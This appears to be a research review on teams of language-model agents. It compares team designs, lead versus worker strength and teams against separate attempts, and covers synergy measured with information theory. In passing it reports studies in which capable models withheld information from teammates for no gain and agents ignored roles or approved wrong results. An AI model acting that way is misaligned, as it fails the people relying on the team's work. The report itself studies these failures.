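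Samway and colleagues explain this by saying that agents can learn how a hidden program behaves only by trying it out, so each additional planner finds out something new, while additional implementers split the code into more files for the lead to integrate. Delegating implementation worked best on another benchmark, which supplied the files and function names in advance but had only 16 tasks. Letting agents message each other while they worked did not raise scores, and it lowered them by 4.4 to 7.1 points for teams of Luna agents.

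These experiments show where a team should spend money, but not whether a team is the best use of it. All agents ran at medium reasoning effort. The comparison with a single agent does not show whether one agent at a higher effort setting, or several solo attempts with a good verifier, would have done as well as the team for the same money.

### Which role needs the strongest model?

Samway and colleagues found that the lead agent limits how well a team can perform. With the same Luna workers, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it another 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10.3% below a single Sol agent, so adding workers did not make up for the weaker lead.

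*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also found that the lead agent mattered most, but that teams of small models could beat much larger single models. Its benchmarks covered fact-finding, science questions and mathematics, and required many tool calls. Letting the lead write out its reasoning produced the largest gains, while letting the workers do so helped little or did harm.

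Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong lead for all three companies' models. This may be because the workers do the hard part of web research, which is finding the right page and reading it properly, whereas the lead wrote the whole program in Samway and colleagues' planning teams. The strongest model may belong wherever the hardest work is, which varies by task.

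### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of failed team runs and sorted what had gone wrong into 14 kinds of failure, which human annotators could identify consistently (an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). They fall into three groups:

- Poor specification, where an agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps, or doesn't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, where one withholds information that another needs, ignores another's input, or fails to ask when something is unclear.
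- Weak verification, where the team stops too early or approves a wrong result.

Kim and colleagues used a related scheme to compare designs. Agents working alone left out previously established facts in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% when a lead combined the results. The rate of coordination errors, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same task, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had more channels between agents and so more ways to fail.

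Writing code is particularly hard for two agents to do together. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that two models working together did worse than one alone, as one would expect from Cognition's argument.

#### Averaging away the expert

A team can also settle on a wrong answer after discussion, even when one member had the right one. Pappu and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models organise themselves, without fixed roles, and compared each group with its best member. The groups consistently did worse, by up to 37.6%, even when the prompt said which member was the expert. They could identify the expert, but tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and did so more as the group grew.

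Suppose three agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The expert says 100 and the others say 160 and 190. If they settle on the average, the team answers 150. A lead that could recognise the expert's answer would submit 100, but it would then be acting as a verifier and would need to be as reliable as one. The groups' habit of compromise did make them harder to mislead when one member deliberately gave bad answers.

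Stronger models don't necessarily make better team members. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight models a task in which an agent could help the group by sharing information without losing anything itself, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate failures to cooperate from failures at the task, and found that several capable models withheld information for no gain. A small reward for sharing improved these models' results. Models that struggled with the task itself roughly doubled their results when given an explicit protocol.

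### Nearly two thousand agents, one per gene

Gene research can avoid most of these problems because its parts hardly depend on each other. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presented a study with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. It used data from about eight million mouse brain cells in which PerturbAI had disrupted genes one at a time. The study used 1,946 agents, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). They ran on GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences.

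Each agent took one genetic change, examined how the cells had responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then merged the reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses and published studies. One agent noticed that disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease with Parkinson-like symptoms, raised the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. It connected this with earlier work on faulty cholesterol transport. The whole analysis took 32 minutes.

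*OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a test of an orchestrated team against a single agent. Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. They preferred the team's report in 75% of judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest a tie. On the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 publications and the single agent cited 11.

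IT之家 does not mention any attempt to give the two sides equal budgets. The team had 1,946 context windows and the single agent had one, so the gap in citations may mostly reflect how much text each side could read. A useful control would have been a single agent that worked through the genes in turn, starting each with an empty context window. It could probably have written much the same reports, but far more slowly.

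The experts' preference is also a weak measure of whether the reports are right. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* points out that it doesn't directly measure accuracy, that the "months to a year" human researchers would supposedly need is PerturbAI's own estimate, and that no human team worked alongside for comparison. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced it, and the link between DCTN1 and cholesterol is still a hypothesis that needs laboratory testing.

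## Can a team solve what separate copies cannot?

The gene study could give every agent its own part because the problem came in nearly two thousand parts. A puzzle with unknown rules, or a program that has to run faster, doesn't split up so easily. Several copies can still work on it, either by making separate attempts, as in best-of-n, or by working side by side and telling one another what they find. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared these two arrangements in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, using best@k for the best result of k separate agents and team@k for the result of k communicating agents.

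### A team without a leader

All members of a team run the same model with the same prompt, and none has a role or gives orders. Each has its own context window, and they communicate through shared files:

1. Each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a folder. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so two agents can't take the same slot.
2. The agent writes down its approach and reads the others'. If an agent with a lower number already has the same approach, it picks a different one.
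3. After every attempt, the agent records the score in a shared log.
4. It publishes what it has found, including failures, with enough evidence for others to repeat the result.
5. It switches to another member's approach if that approach has clearly beaten its own in a repeated measurement, if its own is blocked, or if time is running out. Even then, it keeps one real difference until the end.

The separate agents had the same model, reasoning effort and resources per agent as the team. But the team prompt told agents never to stop early and to change their approach after three attempts without improvement. In one experiment, the software also made faster team members wait for slower ones. Park and colleagues describe both measures only for teams, so some of the gain may come from better working habits. They could check this by giving separate agents the same instructions.

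### Five agents on ARC-AGI-3

The main experiment used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. An agent sees a grid and some controls but gets no instructions, so it has to play to learn what the controls do and how to win. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent may use up to five times as many actions per level as the human baseline. Team members play separate copies of the game, so if one clears a level, the others still have to clear it themselves.

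Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that almost always fails these games when it plays alone. (GPT-6 Astra now does well on them.) They ran 64 separate agents and 20 teams of each size on every game. A team solves a game if any member clears all the levels.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by separate agents (best@k) | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a team (team@k) | 4.6% | 8.0% |
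| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |
| Output tokens those agents need, relative to the team | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |

The average of 8.0% comes from only four games. Teams of five solved FT09 in every trial, while five separate agents solved it in 40% of trials. Teams solved LP85 in 65% of trials, and separate agents never solved it. On the other two games, teams succeeded in three and four trials out of 20, too few to be confident of an advantage over the 8% for separate agents.

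The figure of 33 agents is also uncertain because it depends heavily on two solo successes. The 1,600 solo trials produced eight successes, six on FT09 and one on each of two other games. By the best@k formula, 33 separate agents would almost always solve FT09, solve each of the other two games about half the time, and never solve LP85, which gives the same average as the team's. If the two games with one success each had produced a second, about 21 agents would have been enough, and if neither had produced any, no number of separate agents would have matched the team.

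By the end of the evaluation, a team of five had also written about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five separate agents. A fairer comparison is therefore with about ten separate agents, which would solve 3.9% of the games by the same formula. That reduces the team's advantage from 3.6-fold to about twofold. Judging by these totals, 33 separate agents would use about 3.5 times the team's tokens, somewhat less than the reported 4.9 times.

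### Is LP85 impossible for one agent?

Park and colleagues' strongest claim is that a team can reliably solve a task "that no single agent can solve". Their evidence is the task LP85, which 13 of the 20 teams solved but none of the 64 separate agents did.

Zero successes in 64 trials do not prove that the success rate is zero. If one agent solves the game with probability p, the chance that 64 independent agents all fail is (1 − p)^64. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

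p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%

At that rate, the number of separate agents needed for a 65% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.35) / ln(1 − 0.046) ≈ 22.4

so 23 separate agents could have done as well as a team of five. If p were 1%, it would take 105 agents, and Park and colleagues would still have seen no successes in 64 trials about half the time. If p were zero, no number of agents would be enough. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

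The true rate is probably well below 4.6%, because that limit applies to clearing the fourth of the game's eight levels, which none of the 64 agents did. An agent that cleared it would still have four more levels to go.

The trials establish that a team of five does much better than five separate agents. The team succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (95% confidence interval about 41% to 85%). Even with a single-agent success rate of p = 4.6%, five separate agents would solve LP85 only 21% of the time, and ten would solve it 37% of the time. One agent with five times the usual number of actions succeeded at most 10% of the time on any level.

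The zero is also the result for one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot scaffold with this limit on actions. *Schema* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each cleared all eight levels of LP85 in a different scaffold. Opus 4.8 took 134 actions, compared with 388 in the human baseline. Individual people can solve the game too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that ten people tried each game and that the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten solved completely at first sight.

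### Packing shapes and compressing a classifier

Park and colleagues also tried two tasks that resemble research. In one, a packing task, agents write a program that fits polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares, as in Tetris) into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945, and the best of 60 separate agents scored 0.883. This comparison is fairer than most because both sides used 180 agent-hours and the teams got no extra processors for their additional members. The best published score had been 0.894.

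Park and colleagues traced how the winning team improved its score. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion in the log, wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. That raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares. The strongest agent working separately had also tried the touching rule, but made less progress with it in three hours.

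In the second task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team reached 1,957 bytes, and the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160. The "best-known human" result of 2,461 bytes is Park and colleagues' own compressed version of a public model, so it's not a record that people had competed for. There was only one team run, so we don't know how often a team would do this well.

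In this run, one agent's design had fallen behind, at 1,993 bytes against the team's best of 1,970. The agent combined it with another member's more compact final layer and reached 1,959 bytes. The other member then reordered some of the stored numbers and saved two more bytes. An agent working alone would probably have dropped the first design.

### Why checkable progress helps

Park and colleagues call the mechanism "verified progress sharing". When a score confirms that one agent has made progress, all the others can continue from there. Suppose a task has three stages, and two agents would need these times for each:

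| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| Agent B | 8 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| Team | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If the agents work separately, the first finishes after 14 hours. If they share each breakthrough at no cost, the team needs only the shorter time at every stage. For k agents and m stages, where X_ij is the time agent i needs for stage j,

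T_best = min over agents of (sum over stages of X_ij)

T_team = sum over stages of (min over agents of X_ij)

so the team is never slower. The gap grows with the number of stages, because a separate agent has to be lucky at every stage, while a team needs only one lucky member each time.

Suppose a task has ten stages, each taking an agent one hour on average with a constant chance of success at every moment, and everyone has to stop after four hours. A lone agent finishes in time 0.8% of the time, and at least one of five separate agents does so 4% of the time. A team of five that shares each completed stage finishes 99.5% of the time, which would take about 650 separate agents to match. A few dozen solo trials would probably all fail, making the task look impossible. But any single agent would finish if it had enough time, so the team's advantage in this model is speed.

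The model assumes that agents still search differently after they share a discovery. If the five agents copied one another so closely that they searched like two, the chance of finishing in time would fall from 99.5% to 28%. The prompt therefore tells agents to keep some difference when they switch to another member's approach. Park and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and haven't fitted it to their data.

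*ExComm* (2026) supports the same idea with another method. The method checks claims with tools before passing corrections between parallel agents, and redirects agents whose approaches have become too similar. On competition mathematics and general assistant tasks, it beat the best alternative methods by an average of 5.7% with one small model and 5.0% with another.

### Where teams did no better

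Teams did worse when each member had few tokens or actions, because members need to discover something before they have anything to share. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, separate agents did better than teams on ARC-AGI-3. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal number of actions among five members, the team never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent with the same total number of actions.

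Sharing also did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Single Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 52.5% of the tasks and teams of two solved 60.7%, but two separate attempts solved 62.4%. The difference between teams and separate attempts is less than two tasks, so it may be chance. Separate attempts had an advantage because a task counted as solved if either attempt passed the final tests, while the team had to submit a single result.

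Park and colleagues think the main reason is that the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Agents can run some checks earlier, but these may miss important errors. On a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the available check tests subscribing but not whether messages arrive or members can unsubscribe. When agents can't tell whether they have made progress, the task in effect has one stage, and the two formulas above are the same for one stage.

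Messages can also be useless because they repeat what the recipient will learn anyway. That may be why messaging didn't help the coding teams that Samway and colleagues tested. Among Sol agents, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead, which already received each worker's result.

### Ten teams of ten

Park and colleagues compared one team with the same number of separate agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a larger compute budget. An operator with 100 agents could run them separately, as one team, or as ten separate teams of ten and keep the best team's result.

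They tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 12 tasks that included speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent had 12 hours on most tasks. Team members posted notes on a shared forum and again had no leader. Ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran very large teams on four tasks, and on all four the ten small teams beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

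The statistics of taking the best of several draws explain most of this. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. The best of N scores lies near the level that only one score in N exceeds. The chance that a score is more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for z gives

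z ≈ √(2 ln N)

so the best of N scores is about μ + σ√(2 ln N). A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of size k, which gives

expected best ≈ μ_k + σ_k √(2 ln(B/k))

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and spread for teams of that size. One of the tasks is to train a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, scored from 0 to 100. For a budget of 100 agents, the numbers are:

| | 100 separate agents | Ten teams of ten |
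|---|---|---|
| Mean score of one attempt | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Spread | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Number of attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Gain from picking the best, by the formula | 35.8 | 18.2 |
| Expected best, by the formula | 87.9 | 97.2 |
| Expected best, with exact values for a bell curve | 81.7 | 92.1 |
| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

The formula overestimates both results because √(2 ln N) is too high for small N, but it puts them in the right order. The teams lose about half the gain from picking the best because they make a tenth as many attempts, but their mean is 27 points higher, which more than makes up for the loss.

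One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so B/k is 1, its logarithm is zero, and picking the best attempt gains nothing. The team would beat ten small teams only if its mean score were higher than the best of theirs, but average scores fell on all four tasks as teams grew from 64 agents to 100. Wang and colleagues think members of a large team copy one another until they all follow the same approach. On a task about finding underground structures from gravity measurements, one team of 100 scored 27.5, below both the best of 100 separate agents (33.1) and the best of ten teams (34.6).

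The evidence against very large teams is thin because Wang and colleagues ran only one or two teams of 100 per task. Members of those teams also saw only the newest and unread posts, while members of small teams could see the whole list. Ten is not always the best size, since two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100 on the network task.

The comparison with separate agents also has limits. There were only 10 or 11 teams of ten per task, so the "best of ten teams" is close to a single observation. Team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task. The formula predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks, and was least accurate where many runs failed or scores hit a ceiling. The teams' average advantage of 27% at 100 agents came mostly from the formal-proof task, where it was 188%. On the other 11 tasks it averaged 12%.

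A task in which agents had to write a fast graphics-chip program for one layer of a language model gives better evidence than LP85 that teams can do what separate copies can't. The score measures the program's speed. The best of 10 separate agents scored 11.2 on average, the best of 50 scored 11.77 and the best of 100 scored 11.83, so several hundred more would probably not have helped much. This leveling off is visible because the score is continuous, and a row of zeros would not show it. An average team of ten scored 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 separate agents.

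A team that shares its work does not always beat the same number of agents working separately. One team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. On a task to locate the source of groundwater pollution, the average team scored 76.5 and the best of ten separate agents scored 79.9. But team scores varied a lot, so the best of ten teams reached 109.0 (the scale has no upper limit), compared with 89.3 for the best of 100 separate agents. An operator who can run only one team on such a task may do better with separate agents.

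### Adding a manager

Wang and colleagues then replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. The workers couldn't see one another's findings. On the three reported tasks, managed teams did worse than both leaderless teams and separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the average leaderless team.

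A manager agent is useful when it can split a task into parts, as in the coding and finance teams. Here every worker had to improve a complete solution. Workers also spent time waiting for the manager and learned of one another's discoveries only through it. A managed team whose workers could also talk to each other might do better.

Leaders rarely emerged on their own. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 forum runs with Qwen. In one of these runs, the future leader began assigning the next steps eight minutes after another agent found a promising region. The others followed its plan, but the leader also kept one member mostly waiting for about fifty minutes. The team finished fourth of the ten teams of its size.

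### Teams of a small model against a stronger one

A team of ten Qwen agents cost about $180 for 12 hours, roughly as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Wang and colleagues compared five Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, on the eight tasks for which they had at least five Sol runs. The Qwen teams won on four. On the formal-proof task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 and five Sol agents scored 47.9, although a single Sol agent usually beat a single Qwen team.

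Sol's scores were high but varied little between runs, so paying for more runs helped little. The Qwen teams scored lower on average but varied more, so the best of several teams did much better than a typical one. The result depends partly on how one counts costs. When Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by tokens instead of by time on graphics chips, the Qwen teams won on six of the eight tasks. They did not test teams of Sol agents, so the comparison is between teams of a small model and separate copies of a large one.

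Teams also helped a stronger model less. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten beat separate agents on three tasks and tied on three. Separate agents did slightly better on the formal proofs, and they led on a computer-security task until both sides reached the maximum score. On tasks that were easy for DeepSeek, a single agent already scored close to the maximum, so a team had little room to improve.

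## How can a group's contribution be measured apart from its members'?

Researchers compare teams with different baselines. Pappu and colleagues used each group's best member, Kim and colleagues used a single agent with a matching budget, and Park and colleagues used the best of k separate agents. The same team can look good or bad depending on the baseline.

Suppose three agents each try the same ten tasks alone. Agent A solves tasks 1 to 5, agent B solves 1, 2, 3 and 6, and agent C solves 1, 2 and 7. As a team they solve six, and so does a single agent with three times the tokens.

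| Baseline | Tasks solved | Result for the team, which solves six |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 4 | Gain of 2 |
| Best member (A) | 5 | Gain of 1 |
| One agent with the whole team's budget | 6 | No difference |
| At least one of the three separate agents (best@3) | 7 | Loss of 1 |

The average member is the easiest baseline to beat, since a team can do it just by following its best member, A. The best member is harder to beat, but to use that agent alone, an operator would have to know in advance which one it is. If all three agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, A did better only by luck, and choosing it as the baseline afterwards sets the standard a little too high.

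Without a verifier to pick out the correct attempts, nobody can get all seven tasks counted by best@3, so the team's six may be the best result available. The equal-budget baseline suits an operator deciding how to spend money, although a single agent with three times the tokens will usually take longer than the team. Experimenters still have to decide whether to equalise tokens, steps or cost.

None of these comparisons shows how the members produced the group's result. A team might solve six tasks because the agents combined what each had found, or because one agent did all the work.

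### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the result removes that bit, while seeing a separate toss doesn't. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, sorts the information that several sources have about a target. Say two agents are reading files to find out which server crashed. If only one of them has read a file that names the server, that agent's information is unique. If both have read it, their information is redundant. If one file says that the server in the hottest room crashed and the other says which room was hottest, neither agent knows the answer alone but the two files together settle it. This is synergistic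 information. For two sources, the amounts add up like this:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

The XOR function is a pure case of synergy. Two agents each see one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and have to say whether the bits differ.

| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
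| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Whether agent 1 sees a 0 or a 1, the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so what it sees gives it zero bits of information about the answer. The same is true of agent 2. Together, the two observations determine the answer, so they provide one bit of information. In the equations above, the first two left-hand sides are zero, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergistic. Each agent alone is right half the time, but once one tells the other what it saw, they are always right.

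A single agent that saw both bits would also always be right, so the synergy here comes only from splitting the information between two agents.

### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a game psychologists had used with people. Ten instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the instances learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are.

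The game is hard for agents that behave alike. If the target is 137 and all ten guess 13, the sum is 130, which is too low. If they all then guess 14, the sum is 140, which is too high, and they can alternate between the two forever. To win, they have to guess different numbers, such as seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

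In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to "complement the group".

The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts, so Riedl examined how the agents' guesses were related. In the pair test, he measured how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. In the group test, he used the group's error V, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target, and calculated

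I(V now; V next) − Σ I(guess of agent k now; V next)

A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The trio test measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best pair among them does.

Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round. This resembles the philosopher William Wimsatt's way of identifying mere aggregates, by checking whether exchanging the parts changes the whole.

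| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy in the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group test above zero, after correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| The third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.03) | No | No |

The instruction to think about others clearly affected the groups, but mostly their alignment. The groups became more predictable, and the differences between their members became steadier, with some consistently guessing lower than others. But two agents gave about as much information about the group's next error as three did, so the extra predictability was largely redundant. This prompt also produced the fewest groups with significant synergy in the pair test.

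Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups with both did better (p = 0.014), which Riedl takes to mean that a group needs shared direction as well as complementary roles. Among four other models, telling agents to think about others improved on personas alone only with Llama 3.1 70B, where it raised success from 59% to 61%. With Qwen3, a reasoning model, it lowered success from 71% to 58%. Qwen3 agents had also got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

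Riedl says he is not trying to show that a team beats a solo agent, and on this task it almost certainly would not. Ten guesses of up to 50 add up to at most 500, so a single agent could find the total in at most nine attempts by halving the range each time. The game is hard for the group because its ten agents can't talk to each other and each controls only one of the ten guesses.

### A proposed standard for claims of emergence

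In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Rosas propose this approach as a general requirement for claims of emergence. Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for several different quantities, such as a team's gain over independent agents or the interaction between parts of a neural network, so their claims are hard to compare or dispute. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They contrast this with the older use of "emergent abilities" for sudden jumps in performance as models grow, which can result from how a test is scored.

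Riedl and Rosas don't expect everyone to calculate the full decomposition. Sometimes a researcher can instead rule out the alternatives, as they do with an earlier study of people answering questions with an AI's help. On questions that the AI could not solve by itself, the improvement can't come from the AI's knowledge alone. On those that were also very hard for the person, the two have little knowledge in common. People still improved on these questions, so Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining improvement to synergy. The argument is not conclusive, because an AI that gets a question wrong may still mention a useful step.

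Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI merely prompts a person to remember something they already knew, because the knowledge appeared only in the interaction. By the same reasoning, a checker that gets a model to produce a proof it could have written on its own would create synergy. So a group of copies that met Riedl and Rosas's standard might only be bringing out what a member could already do.

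Riedl and Rosas add that identical, synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. Copies of one model can provide more than that, since the two agents in the XOR example could share weights and still have different bits. The copies need different information or different roles, and a role helps only if it changes more than an agent's wording, as Yang and colleagues found with personas.

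### Why the measurements are fragile

Estimating synergy takes a lot of data. Even when Riedl reduced every guess to "high" or "low", the pair test needed the probabilities of 16 combinations (four for the current guesses times four for the next ones), and each game provided only one observation per round. With three levels there are 81 combinations. Small samples tend to inflate estimates of information, so Riedl smoothed his and compared them with shuffled games.

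The choice of correction can reverse which prompts appear to create synergy. With three levels, when Riedl removed a simple time trend, the groups told to think about others showed no pair synergy (p = 0.99), while groups given the other two prompts did. When he instead corrected for what agents following a fixed search strategy would do, only the groups told to think about others showed any (p = 0.025). He considers the second correction stricter and more relevant.

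In the group test, about 3.5% of GPT-4.1 groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling all 600 groups, which gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups were significant and pooling gave p = 1.

The full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of possible kinds of shared and joint information grows so fast. Riedl therefore tested his groups of ten in pairs and trios, which misses anything that only four or more agents do together. The group test covers all ten at once, but it subtracts the same redundant information more than once, so a negative result is inconclusive.

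The theory also doesn't specify what counts as a part or a target. In the XOR example, treating the two agents as one part gives no synergy, because that part contains all the information needed for the answer. Riedl's target in the group test was the next error, which can be very predictable without ever reaching zero.

Researchers also disagree on how to define redundancy. The three equations above contain four unknowns, so solving them requires another rule. A common rule defines redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose the two agents now have to say whether both bits are 1. Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer, and both together give 0.81. Under the common rule, 0.31 bits are redundant, none are unique and 0.5 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also describe a measure based on how much someone could reveal about the answer without revealing either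 agent's bit. By that measure, the synergy is 0.31 bits.

The choice can also bias the result. Riedl calls the common rule conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but rearranging the equations gives

synergistic = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundant

so every bit of overestimated redundancy adds a bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose. They want researchers to say which definition, parts, target and time step they used, and to check the result with a second definition.

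### Collective intelligence in human groups

Psychologists have tried to separate a group's contribution from its members' without measuring information. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern summarised by a single factor called general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

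In two studies, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, called c, accounted for 43% and 44% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18% and 20%. In the first study, with 40 groups, c correlated with how well a group later played checkers against a computer (r = 0.52). Neither the members' average intelligence (r = 0.18) nor that of the smartest member (r = 0.13) significantly predicted how well the group played. Groups scored higher on c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took turns speaking more equally.

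The c factor measures how groups differ from one another, not whether a group does better than its best member. The group with the highest c in the study could still lose at checkers to one of its own members playing alone. The correlation between c and the smartest member's intelligence was 0.27, which was not significant. But with only 40 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.54, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

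Crede and Howardson (2017) disputed the factor in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, where they re-examined the evidence and argued that it was not yet sufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and found strong support for a general factor. Riedl led both this analysis and the guessing-game study, and Woolley was a co-author of the 2021 analysis.

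Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the combined analysis included only studies that used one online set of tests, and that most of the published work it left out had reached different conclusions. In one such study, by Bates and Gupta, members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe and colleagues' own data, from only 29 groups, two factors fitted better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed what appear to be the same 1,356 groups as the combined analysis and found a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

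Much of the dispute is about how far c merely reflects members' intelligence, which differs from group to group. With AI agents, an experimenter can remove that difference by building every team from the same weights, so that only the prompts, the orchestration and chance vary. Riedl's ten-agent groups met this condition, but they all played the same game, so his results can't show whether a group that coordinates well in that game would also do well on another task.

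## Do more copies bring new abilities or the same results sooner?

A single agent that fails to solve a problem in the time a team takes might still solve it with more time. Researchers disagree about how much of a large group's success comes from speed and how much from new abilities.

Nicholas Carlini argues in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that teams of agents can do much more than one agent. At Anthropic, he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Experiments by Park and colleagues support his view, since their teams often solved a game that none of 64 separate agents solved.

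Ramez Naam, a futurist writing on the blog Noahpinion, thinks adding agents mostly increases speed and helps much less with harder problems. Carlini's compiler is also compatible with this view. The 16 agents averaged about 125 sessions each, and a single agent might have completed all 2,000 in a row, but much more slowly.

### How to tell speed from a new ability

Let S_N(t) be the share of tasks that a group of N agents has solved after t hours. If the group is only faster than a single agent, then

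S_N(t) = S_1(g · t)

where g is the speed-up. With g = 4, the group's score after two hours equals the single agent's after eight. Both curves eventually level off at the same height, and the group gets there sooner. If the group has a new ability, its curve levels off higher, and the single agent never catches up however long it works.

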